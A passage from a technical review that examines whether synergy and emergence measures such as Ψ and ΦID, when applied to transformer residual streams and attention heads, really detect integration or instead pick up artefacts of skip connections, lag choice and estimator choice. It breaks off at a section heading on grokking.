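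In the calculation of Ψ, V is the third token's state, and the parts are the three token states from the same run. The parts carry 1, 2 and 3 bits about V's future, so Ψ is 3 − 6 = −3. With these parts, Ψ cannot be positive for any text or model, because V is one of the parts and its term cancels the first one. A finer division, such as into the separate numbers of the third token's state, could give a positive Ψ, but Chen and colleagues didn't compute Ψ for one.

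In this setup, token position serves as the scale from micro to macro, and depth serves as time. A macro description normally leaves out detail about a fixed system, as the average position of a flock leaves out where each bird is. Moving to a later token instead enlarges the system by adding text. The score then rises because longer texts have more entropy, even if the description becomes no coarser.

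Depth also contributes little as a time axis. Each block has its own weights, and Chen and colleagues sensibly estimate each step separately before averaging over the blocks. They justify averaging by pointing out that the values are similar. For the third animal in a list, the estimates at the 11 steps run from 10.68 to 11.20 bits. But if the last token's state identifies the text at every block, the exact value is the same for any pair of blocks, adjacent or ten apart. The measure then can't detect what any particular block does.

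If the values are exact, a positive score shows that the last token's state depends on more than one token of the text, which attention makes almost inevitable. It doesn't show that the text has meaning, that the model has understood it, or that the tokens together carry information they don't carry individually.

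## Whether the residual stream behaves like a process in time

Each unit of a transformer's residual stream (one number in the vector) keeps the same position from the first layer to the last, unlike the neurons of a plain feedforward network. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 treat the stream's successive states as moments in time. None of them computes Ψ or ΦID, but their measurements help test whether depth meets the requirements for a time axis. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to ΦID, because its analysis of what layers contribute includes time-delayed mutual information, the quantity that ΦID splits into parts.

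### One layer as one step of a differential equation

A differential equation specifies how fast a quantity x changes at each moment s. Euler's method solves it approximately by taking many short steps of size δ:

x(s + δ) = x(s) + δ · φ(x(s), s)

Here φ is the rate of change. A layer with a skip connection carries its input forward unchanged and adds its own output f:

x(ℓ + 1) = x(ℓ) + f(x(ℓ), ℓ)

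A residual update is an Euler step with step size δ = 1. *Layer-Parallel Training for Transformers* (2026) uses this interpretation to spread a transformer's layers over many devices during training.

The shared form proves little by itself, because any function that returns a vector of the same length as its input can be written as that input plus a remainder. For example, a layer that adds f(x) = −2x to its input x turns 1 into −1 and −1 into 1. No smooth differential equation for a single number can do this, because the paths from 1 and −1 would have to meet, and from then on they would be the same path.

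*Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?* (Sander, Ablin and Peyré, 2022) shows when a residual network with N layers approaches a differential equation as N grows. Each update has to shrink in proportion to 1/N, and the layers' functions have to change smoothly with depth. Keeping the weights within bounds isn't enough. Suppose the state starts at 0, the weights alternate between 1 and −1, and each layer adds its squared weight divided by N. The network's state ends at 1 however large N is. In the matching differential equation, the state ends at 1/3, because the weight moves back and forth between 1 and −1 at a constant rate and its square averages 1/3.

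Starting weights drawn independently at random for each layer don't vary smoothly with depth. *Scaling ResNets in the Large-depth Regime* (2022) shows that, with suitably scaled updates, networks with such weights approach a stochastic differential equation, which includes random noise throughout. Training doesn't reliably fix this. In *Scaling Properties of Deep Residual Networks*, Cohen, Cont and colleagues (2021) found that trained networks can approach an alternative ordinary differential equation, a stochastic one, or neither, depending on the architecture.

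The same conditions apply to transformers. According to *A Geometric Theory for Nonequilibrium Transformer Dynamics* (2026), multiplying both updates in a transformer block by δ makes the block match an Euler step with an error of order δ². This error is small only if δ is small, but in an ordinary transformer δ is 1. *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (2026) proves that a transformer converges to a single continuous flow, assuming its layers' weights converge to a limiting path. *Dynamic System Inspired Continuous Large Language Model for AI4Science Tasks* (2026) converts existing Qwen3 models to continuous depth, but each block keeps its own weights, so the result is continuous only in pieces.

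Emergence measures need only states and a rule that links them, not a differential equation. Smoothness across layers would still help, because neighbouring layers would then follow almost the same rule and researchers could pool a few of them.

### Small steps in unrelated directions

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, looked for smoothness in trained language models by measuring the angle between a token's states after successive layers. In Pythia-410m, the first and last layers turned the state by nearly 90 degrees, while most middle layers each turned it by about 26 degrees. This pattern held for 99.6% of tokens. In deeper Pythia models, the middle layers turned the state by smaller angles, roughly proportional to 1/depth, so the condition on the size of the updates holds approximately.

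The smoothness condition doesn't seem to hold. On a smooth path, successive updates point in almost the same direction, but Liu and colleagues found only weak correlations between them.

Liu and colleagues also trained small residual networks to imitate a network with 128 layers. When the imitated network used the same weights in every layer, which makes its path smooth, the depth-dependent part of the error fell roughly as 1/depth³ by the end of training. When its layers had independent weights, the error fell as 1/depth. Published losses of real language models gave an exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3, much closer to the result for independent weights. They conclude that most layers do similar work and reduce error by averaging, although they can't rule out other mechanisms that would produce the same results.

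### Following single units through the layers

In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) followed the 4,096 units of Llama 3.1 8B through its 32 layers. They recorded each unit twice per layer, before attention and before the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which gives 64 moments. Their ensemble was the last token of each of 1,000 passages from WikiText-2.

They correlated each unit's values at one moment with its values at the next, across the passages. The correlations started above 0.8 and grew with depth. The correlations were higher across the attention stage than across the MLP stage, so the steps between the 64 moments alternate between two kinds. A lag of one full layer avoids this alternation because it always includes one stage of each kind.

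The mutual information between a unit's successive values dropped sharply in the early layers while the correlations were rising. This is odd, because if the values were normally distributed, mutual information would rise with correlation, from 0.74 bits at a correlation of 0.8 to 1.68 bits at 0.95. Fernando and Guitchounts suggest that the model spreads information over more dimensions while favouring simpler, linear relationships in later layers.

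A few extreme inputs could also produce the mismatch. Suppose a unit takes a huge value at both moments on 1% of passages, and on the rest takes small values that are unrelated from one moment to the next. The correlation between its values at the two moments is close to 1, but their mutual information is only about 0.08 bits.

The drop may also come from how mutual information was estimated. The printed formula adds up probability densities without multiplying them by the spacing between the points. If Fernando and Guitchounts computed it that way, with a fixed number of points spread over the data, doubling all activations would cut the estimate to a quarter without changing the true mutual information. Activations grow with depth, and Fernando and Guitchounts note that the drop coincides with this growth.

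The correlations support treating a unit as the same variable in successive layers, as Ψ and ΦID require, but they don't show that single units are the right parts. Rotating the coordinates of the whole stream and adjusting the weights to match would change the units without changing the network's outputs. Ψ could then change even though the computation stayed the same.

### Self-prediction from the skip connection

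We should expect high correlations between layers when each layer copies its input forward. In *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) calculated how much similarity this copying alone produces. They ran sixteen language models on 10,000 passages and averaged each layer's states over the tokens of each passage. Their similarity score, centred kernel alignment (CKA), is high if passages that lie close together in one layer also lie close together in another. It ranges from 0 to 1, and rotating the coordinates doesn't change it.

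From ρ(k), the average similarity of layers k steps apart, they computed an effective depth for a model with L layers:

effective depth = L / [ 1 + 2 Σₖ (1 − k/L) ρ(k) ], with k running from 1 to L − 1

Statisticians use the same formula to calculate how many independent observations a correlated time series is equivalent to. The result is L, the number of layers, if the layers are unrelated and 1 if they are all alike. It ranged from 1.08 to 2.30 in the sixteen models, which have 6 to 64 layers.

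These low values don't mean that most layers do nothing. Suppose each layer adds an update of the same size, unrelated to the others. The similarity between the states after i and j layers is then i/j, because the later state still contains everything in the earlier one. With 32 layers, neighbouring states have an average similarity of 0.90, and the effective depth is 2L/(L + 1), or 1.94. Llama 3.1 8B has an average similarity of 0.96 and an effective depth of 1.47. With random weights, the same architecture has an effective depth of about 1.1, so training made this model's states less alike across layers.

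Fifteen of the sixteen models scored below the value for unrelated updates, mostly because their updates resemble one another. In Llama, updates from neighbouring layers have a CKA similarity of 0.81. This is consistent with the weak correlations that Liu and colleagues found, because the two studies measure different things. If two layers write the same fact about a passage in different directions, the angle between their updates can be 90 degrees while their CKA similarity is 1.

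Gahtan and colleagues also weakened the skip connection directly. They trained 12-layer character-level networks on Shakespeare, multiplying the carried state by a factor γ at every attention and MLP stage. The similarity between neighbouring layers was 0.96 with a full skip connection and 0.95 with γ = 0.75. With γ = 0.25 the similarity fell to 0.52. But at γ = 0.5 and below, the networks learned little more than how often each character occurs. One can't simply remove the skip connection to see what self-prediction remains, because the network may no longer train.

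The random walkers discussed earlier show how this could affect Ψ. If each unit starts at zero and every layer adds an independent, normally distributed amount of the same typical size, each unit is a random walker that takes one step per layer. The table gives the values, in bits, for the average of ten such units, along with the persistent synergy between two of them, calculated using ΦID with MMI as the redundancy measure.

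| Step | Average's information about its next value | Ψ of the average | Persistent synergy of two units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 to 2 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| Layer 10 to 11 | 1.73 | 1.04 | 3.46 |
| Layer 31 to 32 | 2.50 | 1.76 | 5.00 |

Both measures are positive and rise with depth, although no unit affects another. They rise because each new update is smaller relative to what the stream already holds. A researcher who found such a curve in a language model could mistake it for emergence that grows from layer to layer.

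Computing the same measure on a network with random weights would give a baseline. Another option is to use the differences between successive states, which removes whatever the stream carries forward unchanged. But some of that content is useful. In *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026), a classifier given the state at one layer answered 68.6% of the questions in a science test correctly, compared with 62.2% for one given only the differences. The differences also form an incomplete state, because each update depends on the whole stream, not just the previous update.

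### A rule that changes with depth

In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) measured each layer's rule through its Jacobian, a table of how much each output number changes per small change in each input number. They computed Jacobians for Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B on 1,000 WikiText-2 passages.

One of their measures compares the 64 directions that a layer amplifies most with the directions in which those signals leave the layer. An overlap of 1 means the layer stretches the signals in place, while unrelated directions would give about 0.016. In Llama, the overlap rose from 0.04 at layer 2 to 0.70 at layer 29, so early layers mostly turn these signals in new directions, while late layers mostly preserve their directions.

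Much of this change comes from the skip connection, whose Jacobian is the identity (every number passes through unchanged). With the identity subtracted, the overlap stayed below about 0.20 at every depth, and the size of the remainder relative to the full Jacobian fell from 0.963 to 0.518. ΦID values could therefore be higher for transfer between units in early layers and for storage in late ones simply because the layers' own contributions become relatively smaller with depth.

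Fernando and Guitchounts repeated the measurement on the untrained OLMo model. The overlap was 0.64 in the early layers, 0.95 in the middle layers and 0.98 in the late layers, so the middle and late layers followed similar rules. Training lowered these values to 0.43, 0.65 and 0.86, respectively. Pooling layers is therefore harder to justify after training.

The Jacobians were computed by running each block on the last token's state alone. Attention could then use information only from that token, so the Jacobians describe a simpler rule than the one the model applies to a whole passage.

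A result in Kayal and Dashti's *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (2026) seems to favour pooling. They ran Qwen2.5-3B on 100 prompts from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a collection of exam questions. For each subject, they pooled the transitions between all 36 layers and fitted a single matrix to predict each state from the one before. The average error was 18.4% of the state's size.

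The operator is accurate mostly because the state changes little. On five subjects, its error was 19.0%, compared with 24.5% for predicting no change. The fit also varied with depth.

| Transition in Qwen2.5-3B | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Embedding to layer 1 | −0.04 |
| Layer 1 to 2 | 0.35 |
| Layer 2 to 3 | 0.48 |
| Layers 3 to 33 | about 0.99 |
| Layer 35 to 36 | 0.73 |

The six other models in the study, from the Qwen and Llama families, also had a nearly linear interior. But "variance explained" here is 1 minus the squared error, so a 10% error gives a score of 0.99. Kayal and Dashti also measure the error relative to the full size of the state, not to how much the state differs between prompts. If a large part of the state is the same for every prompt, predicting that part raises the score, although it carries no information in the sense relevant to Ψ and ΦID.

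A single operator can also apply different updates at different depths if the layer can be inferred from the state. It often can, because the size of the residual stream grows with depth. Pooling the layers can then create mutual information from this growth. Suppose a unit's value is the number of its layer, whatever the text. The mutual information between any two particular layers is zero, because the value never varies within a layer. Pooling the 31 steps between 32 layers gives log₂ 31, or 4.95 bits, because each value determines the next. Rescaling every unit within each layer would remove this effect, but the layers would still apply different updates.

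### Many texts instead of one long run

Even if all layers shared one rule, a single text would provide very little data. It gives 31 transitions between 32 layers, while two units with two possible values each already have 16 possible transitions. All four studies therefore draw their ensemble from many inputs. A thousand passages give a thousand observations of each step. This is enough to apply ΦID to two units if the analysis only distinguishes high from low values, but with 8 bins per unit there are 4,096 combinations to estimate. Llama's units also form about 8.4 million pairs, so a researcher would have to select some pairs or combine units into groups.

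The result then depends on the choice of texts. As with the English and French texts earlier, two units in successive layers can share information merely because both respond to the same words. Within the simplified block, the Jacobians can distinguish this from one unit influencing the other, because they show what happens when a single unit changes.

The last token's state, which the Information Emergence score uses, is also incomplete. Averaging the states over tokens, as Gahtan and colleagues did, doesn't solve this, because attention uses the separate states, which can't be recovered from their average. For a passage of 100 tokens in Llama, the complete state has 409,600 numbers.

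The lag, or the number of layers a change passes through, also matters. Fernando and Guitchounts multiplied the Jacobians of successive layers to estimate how many directions of a small change remain noticeable at the end of the stack, giving more weight to directions that the layers pass on more strongly. In Llama, the estimate was about 436 for a change made just before the last layer and about 7 for a change made before the first. In OLMo, the estimate for a change made before the first layer was about 326 in the untrained model and about 42 after training.

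These losses are compatible with the proof that different prompts almost always keep different states, because a difference can become very small without disappearing. But an estimate that sorts values into bins would miss most differences that small. At a lag of one layer, Ψ and ΦID would probably reflect mainly what the skip connection carries forward. Across the whole stack, they would depend much more on the few directions that the layers amplify.

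## Attention heads followed from one generated token to the next

An attention head followed from token to token is the same variable and obeys the same rule at every step, unlike the successive layers of an ordinary transformer. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) count each generated token as one time step. They point out that a brain has an intrinsic time, but time in a transformer can be defined in several ways.

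Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues took their method from *A synergistic core for human brain evolution and cognition*, a 2022 study by Andrea Luppi and co-authors. Luppi's team found that synergy was highest in brain regions associated with complex thought, while redundancy dominated the regions that handle sensation and movement. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues treat attention heads as the counterparts of brain regions and look for a similar "synergistic core".

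### From 100 tokens to a ranking of heads

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues gave each model 60 prompts, ten in each of six categories, which range from correcting a sentence to writing a dialogue about a loss. The model answered each prompt with 100 tokens. At every token, the researchers recorded the length of each head's output vector (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). Each answer gave one series of 100 numbers per head.

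They applied ΦID to every pair of heads at a lag of one token and kept two of the sixteen terms, persistent synergy and persistent redundancy. A model with 144 heads, such as GPT-2 small, has 10,296 pairs. They averaged both terms over the prompts, then over all the pairs that include a given head, to get that head's synergy and redundancy. They ranked the heads by synergy and by redundancy and subtracted the redundancy rank from the synergy rank, so the top heads combine high synergy with low redundancy.

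In models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, the middle layers had the highest ranks and the early and late layers the lowest, forming an inverted U. The same shape appeared in DeepSeek V2 Lite, a mixture-of-experts model, when the researchers used its experts as parts instead of its attention heads. Experts are small networks within each layer, and the layer sends each token to only a few of them.

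This study uses depth only as a tracking axis. A peak in the middle layers doesn't show that the heads there interact mainly with each other, because in a model with 32 layers, about 97% of each head's pairs are with heads in other layers.

Ranks also discard the amounts of synergy. Three heads with 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003 bits get the same ranks as three heads with 1, 2 and 3 bits. To compare models, the researchers rescaled each curve to run from 0 to 1, which also removes differences in height.

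### Which redundancy function?

The paper's methods section defines redundancy with I_min, which Williams and Beer proposed in 2010. For each possible outcome, I_min takes the smallest amount of information that any source gives about that outcome, then averages these amounts over the outcomes. MMI averages over the outcomes for each source first, then takes the smallest result. Suppose there are three equally likely outcomes, and one source detects only the first while the other detects only the second. MMI gives 0.92 bits of redundancy and I_min gives 0.58.

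Despite the printed formula, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues probably used MMI. They don't name a setting, but they computed their values with the public code of Mediano and colleagues, who mostly use MMI. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) used the same code in *Spontaneous Functional Differentiation in Large Language Models* and name MMI as their setting.

The discrepancy matters only in some cases. The two functions agree when two normally distributed sources predict a single normally distributed target, because the source with the weaker correlation is less informative about every outcome. They also agree on the two unrelated coins that keep their faces, where both give one bit of redundancy when there should be none. Switching to I_min therefore wouldn't remove the false persistent synergy this error causes.

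### A second study and its revision

Zhang and colleagues used the same time axis, the same measure of activity and a lag of one token. The model answered ten questions from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, always generating the most probable next token. They scored each head by its persistent synergy minus its persistent redundancy. In Qwen3-8B, their main example, layers 11 to 23 were mostly synergistic, with redundant layers on either side.

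Four more models gave less regular profiles. The synergistic region came early in Qwen3-4B and was wider in Qwen3-14B. In Llama 3.1 8B, synergistic and redundant heads alternated across the intermediate layers, and Gemma 3 12B had a broad, noisy profile.

Zhang and colleagues also treated whole layers as the parts, which let them include the MLPs that Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues had left out. When they measured only the length of each layer's MLP output, the profile of Qwen3-4B changed gradually with depth, while those of Llama and Gemma fluctuated. Adding the attention output usually made the middle region stand out more. The clear core is therefore at least partly a feature of attention, and a study that measured only MLPs might not have described one.

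The two versions of the study make different claims. The first, from March 2026, called the synergistic components the "physical entity of abstract reasoning" and reported a phase transition as tasks became harder. Its evidence for the transition was two plots, one for an easy set of science questions and one for a hard set. Synergistic and redundant heads were mixed together in the easy plot and formed separate clusters in the hard one. Two levels of difficulty can't show whether a change is abrupt, as a phase transition would be. The first version also reported that removing important heads reduced performance by up to 400%, although accuracy can't fall by more than 100%.

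The revision of May 2026 uses the terms "composition-oriented" and "preservation-oriented" heads and demotes the study's network diagrams to supporting material. It places the composition-oriented heads away from the outermost layers, but not necessarily in the centre. This claim fits the four additional models better, but it is also easier to satisfy, because a peak almost anywhere inside the network would count.

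### Unrelated heads can look synergistic

Zhang and colleagues used a Gaussian estimator, which treats all the values as normally distributed and so needs only their correlations. For two values with correlation r, the mutual information is −½ log₂(1 − r²) bits. The table shows what this estimator and MMI measure together for some simple pairs of heads, with results in bits. "Self-correlation" means the correlation between a series and itself one token later.

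| How the two output lengths behave | Persistent synergy | Persistent redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Each drifts separately, self-correlation 0.8 | 1.47 | 0 |
| Each drifts separately, self-correlation 0.4 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Both follow one signal with self-correlation 0.8, each with its own noise | 0.01 | 0.38 |
| Their difference follows a signal with self-correlation 0.9, hidden by noise they share | 1.08 | 0.01 |
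| Only their parity persists, as in the earlier two-bit example | 0 | 0 |

The noise has a quarter of the signal's variance in the third row and nine times the signal's variance in the fourth. In both rows, new noise is drawn at every token.

Only the last two pairs contain information that neither head contains alone. In the fourth row, each length is mostly noise, but the noise cancels when we subtract one from the other. The estimator detects this kind of synergy. The parity carries 0.53 bits from one step to the next, but the estimator misses it because every correlation is zero.

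The first pair has the highest synergy, even though its heads are unrelated. MMI produces the same error here as it does for the two coins. The synergistic core could therefore consist of heads whose output lengths change slowly and for separate reasons, while the heads in the outer layers follow common signals. That would be a real difference between layers, but not evidence that the middle layers integrate information.

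One check would be to pair each head's series with another head's series from a different answer, because series from different answers can't interact. Neither study reports this baseline.

The same error could affect the network diagrams. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues built one network of heads from their synergy and another from their redundancy. The synergy network had shorter paths and the redundancy network had more distinct clusters, as in the human brain. For unrelated heads, MMI gives the highest synergy to pairs of highly predictable heads. This links all the predictable heads to one another, which shortens the paths. Redundancy requires a shared signal, so heads that follow different signals fall into separate clusters. Some of the resemblance to the brain may therefore come from applying the same method to the model and the brain.

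### One text behind all the heads

Even a correct measure of synergy would have to account for every head reading the same text. As with the earlier English and French texts, heads can share a pattern without influencing one another. For example, every full stop might change the output of many heads at once.

In *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*, Ugail and Howard (2026) recorded activations in GPT-2 Medium over 256 generated tokens and combined two measures from neuroscience into an index, Ψ′, which is unrelated to the Ψ of Rosas and colleagues. In one condition, they removed 12 of the 16 heads in each of the top four blocks, which all lie above the blocks they recorded. The removal could therefore affect the recordings only by changing the tokens the model generated. Yet the index for blocks 1 and 4 was 0.44 with the heads removed and 0.20 with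 the model intact. Ugail and Howard suggest altered text as an explanation, though with 15 answers per condition the difference could also be chance.

This complicates the best control in the work on the synergistic core. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues repeated their analysis on checkpoints of Pythia-1B, still using generated tokens as the time axis, and tracked the results over training steps. At the earliest checkpoints, the ranks showed no pattern across layers. The inverted U then appeared gradually and settled into its final shape. Since the architecture stayed the same throughout, it can't fully explain the inverted U.

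A model at the start of training generates almost random tokens. If each checkpoint generated its own answers, as the general procedure implies, the text changed along with the attention heads. Giving every checkpoint the same finished answers as input would separate changes in the heads from changes in the text, since processing a text produces the same activations as generating it.

The control also doesn't resolve the problem of unrelated heads, because training could teach heads to vary slowly and separately. The curve consists of ranks, so its absence early in training means only that synergy didn't yet depend on depth in this way, not that synergy was absent.

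### Short answers that keep changing

An answer of 100 tokens gives 99 transitions, which ΦID treats as repeated samples of one process, but the task can change during the answer. For example, correcting "He go to school every day" takes only a few words, so most of a 100-token answer must be explanation, repetition or something new.

The growing text can also create a trend in the heads' outputs. A head's output is a weighted average of vectors, and the average of n unrelated vectors of equal length is shorter than each of them by a factor of √n. If a head attends evenly to all the text so far while the text grows from 20 to 119 tokens, the length of its output falls by about 59%. The outputs of all such heads would shrink together, and ΦID would count this shared decline as persistent redundancy.

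Slow changes of topic could have a similar effect. According to *Empirical 5/3 Spectral Scaling in Contextual Representations of Language*, a model's representations of successive tokens vary most strongly at long periods. Between periods of 10 and 100 tokens, the power at frequency f is roughly proportional to f^(−5/3), so variation has about 46 times as much power at a period of 100 tokens as at a period of 10. Human and machine-written texts gave nearly the same curve. If the lengths of head outputs behave similarly, one answer contains only a single cycle of the strongest variation, so the output lengths of two heads will often correlate by accident.

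Ugail and Howard also found persistence, using the Hurst exponent, which is 0.5 for unrelated values and higher when a series tends to stay above or below its average. Their GPT-2 recordings averaged 0.72 for reasoning prompts and 0.69 for the same prompts with very random sampling. Their shortest windows were four tokens long, which inflates the exponent, and even unrelated values would give about 0.57. The small drop under random sampling still suggests that much of the persistence doesn't depend on coherent text.

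Persistence leaves each series with fewer independent observations. For two unrelated series with a self-correlation of 0.8, 100 tokens provide about as much evidence as 22 independent observations, and chance correlations of around 0.2 are typical. Averaging over 60 prompts doesn't cancel their effect, because a correlation of either sign increases the mutual information. But the increase is only about 0.03 bits per pair of values, so trends and slow drift are the bigger concern.

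Zhang and colleagues discard a series only if it has fewer than five tokens. A series of five tokens has four transitions, too few for the Gaussian formula for the pair's joint information to give a finite value. Answers to mathematics questions are usually far longer, so the low minimum may never have mattered.

### What the length of a head's output leaves out

In GPT-2 small, a head's output is a vector of 64 numbers, but its length is a single number. Suppose a head writes a vector of constant length that points in one direction for French text and in another for English. ΦID computed from the length would then be zero for every term, even though the vector's direction always indicates the language. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the length is a simplification. It has one advantage over single units of the residual stream, because rotating the coordinates of a head's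 output doesn't change it.

Two lengths also capture only a small part of the complete state, which would include the whole key-value cache, so earlier lengths may help predict the next ones.

Using tokens as time steps also hides the order of events within each forward pass. Suppose a head in layer 3 produces a new random value at every token, and a head in layer 10 copies that value during the same pass. The first head fully determines the second, but successive tokens share no information, so all sixteen ΦID terms are zero. If the value persisted from one token to the next, the copying would appear as persistent redundancy. It would count as transfer only if the copy arrived one token late. Transfer between heads, as defined in ΦID, therefore excludes the most direct route in a transformer, from lower layers to higher ones at the same token.

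### Is one token the right lag for every layer?

Layers differ in how long they respond to a word. Skrill and Norman-Haignere (2023), in *Large language models transition from integrating across position-yoked, exponential windows*, gave GPT-2 small pairs of texts that differed in a single word and measured how much each unit's response changed at that word and afterwards. The effect Δ words later, relative to the effect at the word itself, was close to

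c · (Δ + 1)^(−a) + (1 − c) · e^(−bΔ)

The first part, a power law, fades slowly, while the second fades exponentially. The constant c sets their shares, and larger values of a and b make them fade faster.

| Part of the response | Layer | Median constant | What remains later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 2 | b = 4.39 | 1% after one word |
| Exponential | 6 | b = 0.70 | 50% after one word |
| Power law | 3 | a = 1.02 | 9% after ten words |
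| Power law | 12 | a = 0.51 | 29% after ten words |

The power law's share also grew, from 0.11 in layer 1 to 0.27 in layer 11. LLaMA, a larger model, showed a similar lengthening with depth. In an untrained GPT-2, a word had the same effect at every later distance. This would be expected if attention were spread evenly, which also makes output lengths shrink together as the text grows. Untrained models may therefore have an especially strong shared trend, which would make them an imperfect baseline for ΦID.

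These windows measure how long an input matters, which is different from how well a head predicts itself but related to it. *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2* describes six heads that attend to earlier tokens with weights that fade exponentially over about 50 tokens. Even if the tokens were unrelated, each number in such an average would have a correlation of e^(−1/50), or 0.98, with its value one token later. The Gaussian formula converts this to 2.3 bits of information. The head doesn't need to pass anything to itself to produce this information, because it averages almost the same tokens again. At a lag of 50 tokens, only 0.1 bits would remain.

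These six heads show that windows can vary widely within a layer. Skrill and Norman-Haignere found short windows in early layers because they measured each response relative to the effect at the current word, which dominates in those layers. In such a layer, a lag of one token may be very short for one head and long for another.

Comparing layers at a fixed lag therefore mixes differences in synergy with differences in speed. One could scale the lag to each layer's autocorrelation time, as Rajpal and Goodman did for their chaotic systems, but a pair of heads with very different speeds may have no single suitable lag. A simpler option would be to repeat the analysis at lags of, say, 1, 5 and 20 tokens and see whether the inverted U stays in place. Longer lags would need longer answers, since a lag of 20 leaves only 80 transitions out of 100 tokens.

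Longer windows alone can't explain the inverted U. In GPT-2 the windows keep lengthening towards the top layers, whereas the synergy ranks fall again in the late layers of the models that Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues studied. Differences in speed may help explain the rise, but not the fall.

The right lag may also change within a text. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Information Integration in Large Language Models is Gated by Linguistic Structural Markers*, compared a model's prediction from the last few words of a text with its prediction from all 100 words. In both GPT-2 and Qwen2.5, the difference shrank as the model was given more of the preceding words, and dropped sharply once those words reached back past the start of the current sentence. Removing the last punctuation mark almost eliminated the sharp drop.

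Skrill and Norman-Haignere found that sentence boundaries shortened the windows of GPT-2's later layers even after they removed all punctuation. The two findings can both be correct, because one concerns internal units and the other predictions. A step across a sentence boundary may differ from a step within a sentence, but both count as a lag of one. Estimating ΦID separately for the two kinds of step would show how much the difference matters.

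In *Counting on Thinking* (2026), seven models weighed evidence spread over lists of 20 to 60 letters. They gave more weight to recent letters when they answered directly, but weighted all positions almost equally when they wrote out their reasoning first. A lag that suits direct answers may therefore be too short for answers that follow a long chain of reasoning.

### Damaging the core

Both studies use other evidence besides ΦID. If the ranking reflected only noise or the choice of lag, removing the top heads should do no more damage than removing random ones. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues removed heads one after another, either from most to least synergistic or in random order, and measured how far the damaged model's next-token probabilities moved from those of the intact model. They gave both models the same answers, generated by the intact one, so differences in the text couldn't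 affect the comparison. In all four models they tested, the predictions changed more when they removed the most synergistic heads first.

They then added random noise to the weights of selected heads and tested the models on MATH, a collection of harder mathematics problems. Noise in the most synergistic quarter of the heads reduced accuracy more than noise in randomly chosen heads, and noise in redundant heads did the least harm.

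Zhang and colleagues removed heads in a similar way and measured accuracy on GSM8K. They left the first and last layers intact so that damage to the input or output stages wouldn't dominate the results. Accuracy fell faster when they removed the synergistic heads first than when they removed the redundant ones first, and usually faster than when they removed heads at random.

These experiments show that the rankings contain information about which heads matter, but not that the heads matter because of synergy. Most of the top-ranked heads are in the middle layers, while the random heads come from every depth, so the comparison also tests whether middle layers matter more. Choosing synergistic and redundant heads from the same layer would separate the two explanations.

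A test that uses neither ΦID nor a time axis gives another reason to expect middle layers to matter for reasoning. Zhang and colleagues gave models word patterns such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", which follow the same rule with different words. They trained a classifier to recognise the rule in one vocabulary from what each layer added to the residual stream, then tested it on the other. It worked best in intermediate layers. However, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues cite studies in which removing whole middle layers did little harm. They suggest that those studies used tasks that didn't need much integration. If so, the importance of depth also varies with the task.

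In one intervention, Zhang and colleagues skipped a layer while the model processed the prompt and restored it when the model began to answer. Skipping intermediate layers disturbed the later computation most. This shows that what these layers compute from the prompt affects later tokens, which recordings alone could not show.

Zhang and colleagues tried to isolate the same kind of influence with another test, but probably didn't succeed. They subtracted one layer's contribution from the input of a higher layer and measured the effect at later tokens. According to their formulas, they subtracted it at every position, including those later tokens, so the effect could have arisen entirely within each token. A test for influence across tokens would subtract the contribution only at earlier positions.

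### Training the core

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also asked whether training only the synergistic heads would improve a model more than training others. They updated only half of the heads in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, choosing the most synergistic half, the most redundant half or a random half. They trained the model either with reinforcement learning, which rewards its successful attempts at problems, or with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches it to imitate worked solutions. They repeated the training five times for each choice of heads and tested the model on MATH.

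Under reinforcement learning, training the synergistic half of the attention heads gave the highest accuracy. The advantage was about 1.4 over random heads and about 5.0 over redundant heads, measured as Hedges' g (the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread between runs, with a correction for small samples). Under supervised fine-tuning, the three choices didn't differ significantly.

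Both values of g are large by the usual standards, but g measures the gain relative to the variation between runs, not how many more problems the model solved. If runs typically varied by half a percentage point, a g of 1.4 would mean a gain of 0.7 points. With five runs per group, a g of 1.4 is only just significant (p is about 0.04 in an ordinary t-test), and the data are compatible with values from nearly zero to about 2.8. The evidence for an advantage over redundant heads is much stronger.

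Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues say the two training methods give different results because reinforcement learning promotes generalisation, whereas supervised fine-tuning encourages memorising, which can happen anywhere in the network. They didn't test this explanation directly. Depth is again an alternative explanation, because the synergistic half consists largely of middle-layer heads. Training middle-layer heads chosen without ΦID would show whether the ΦID ranking matters beyond the heads' depth.

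Neither study reports a time-shuffled control, which would put the tokens of each answer in random order before computing ΦID. The ablations and training experiments can't replace this control because they depend on which heads the ranking selects, and a ranking could select important heads even if token order didn't affect it.

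## Training steps, from memorising to generalising

Of these orderings, only training changes the network itself. Researchers have mostly used it as a tracking axis, as with the Pythia-1B checkpoints, the effective information of layers in small classifiers, and the Ψ that Rajpal and Goodman computed at every epoch. *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition* (Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo, 2024) also follows a measure over training, but unlike the others, this measure doesn't compare two states. The paper uses it to study grokking, the late and sudden turn from memorising to generalising.

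### Grokking

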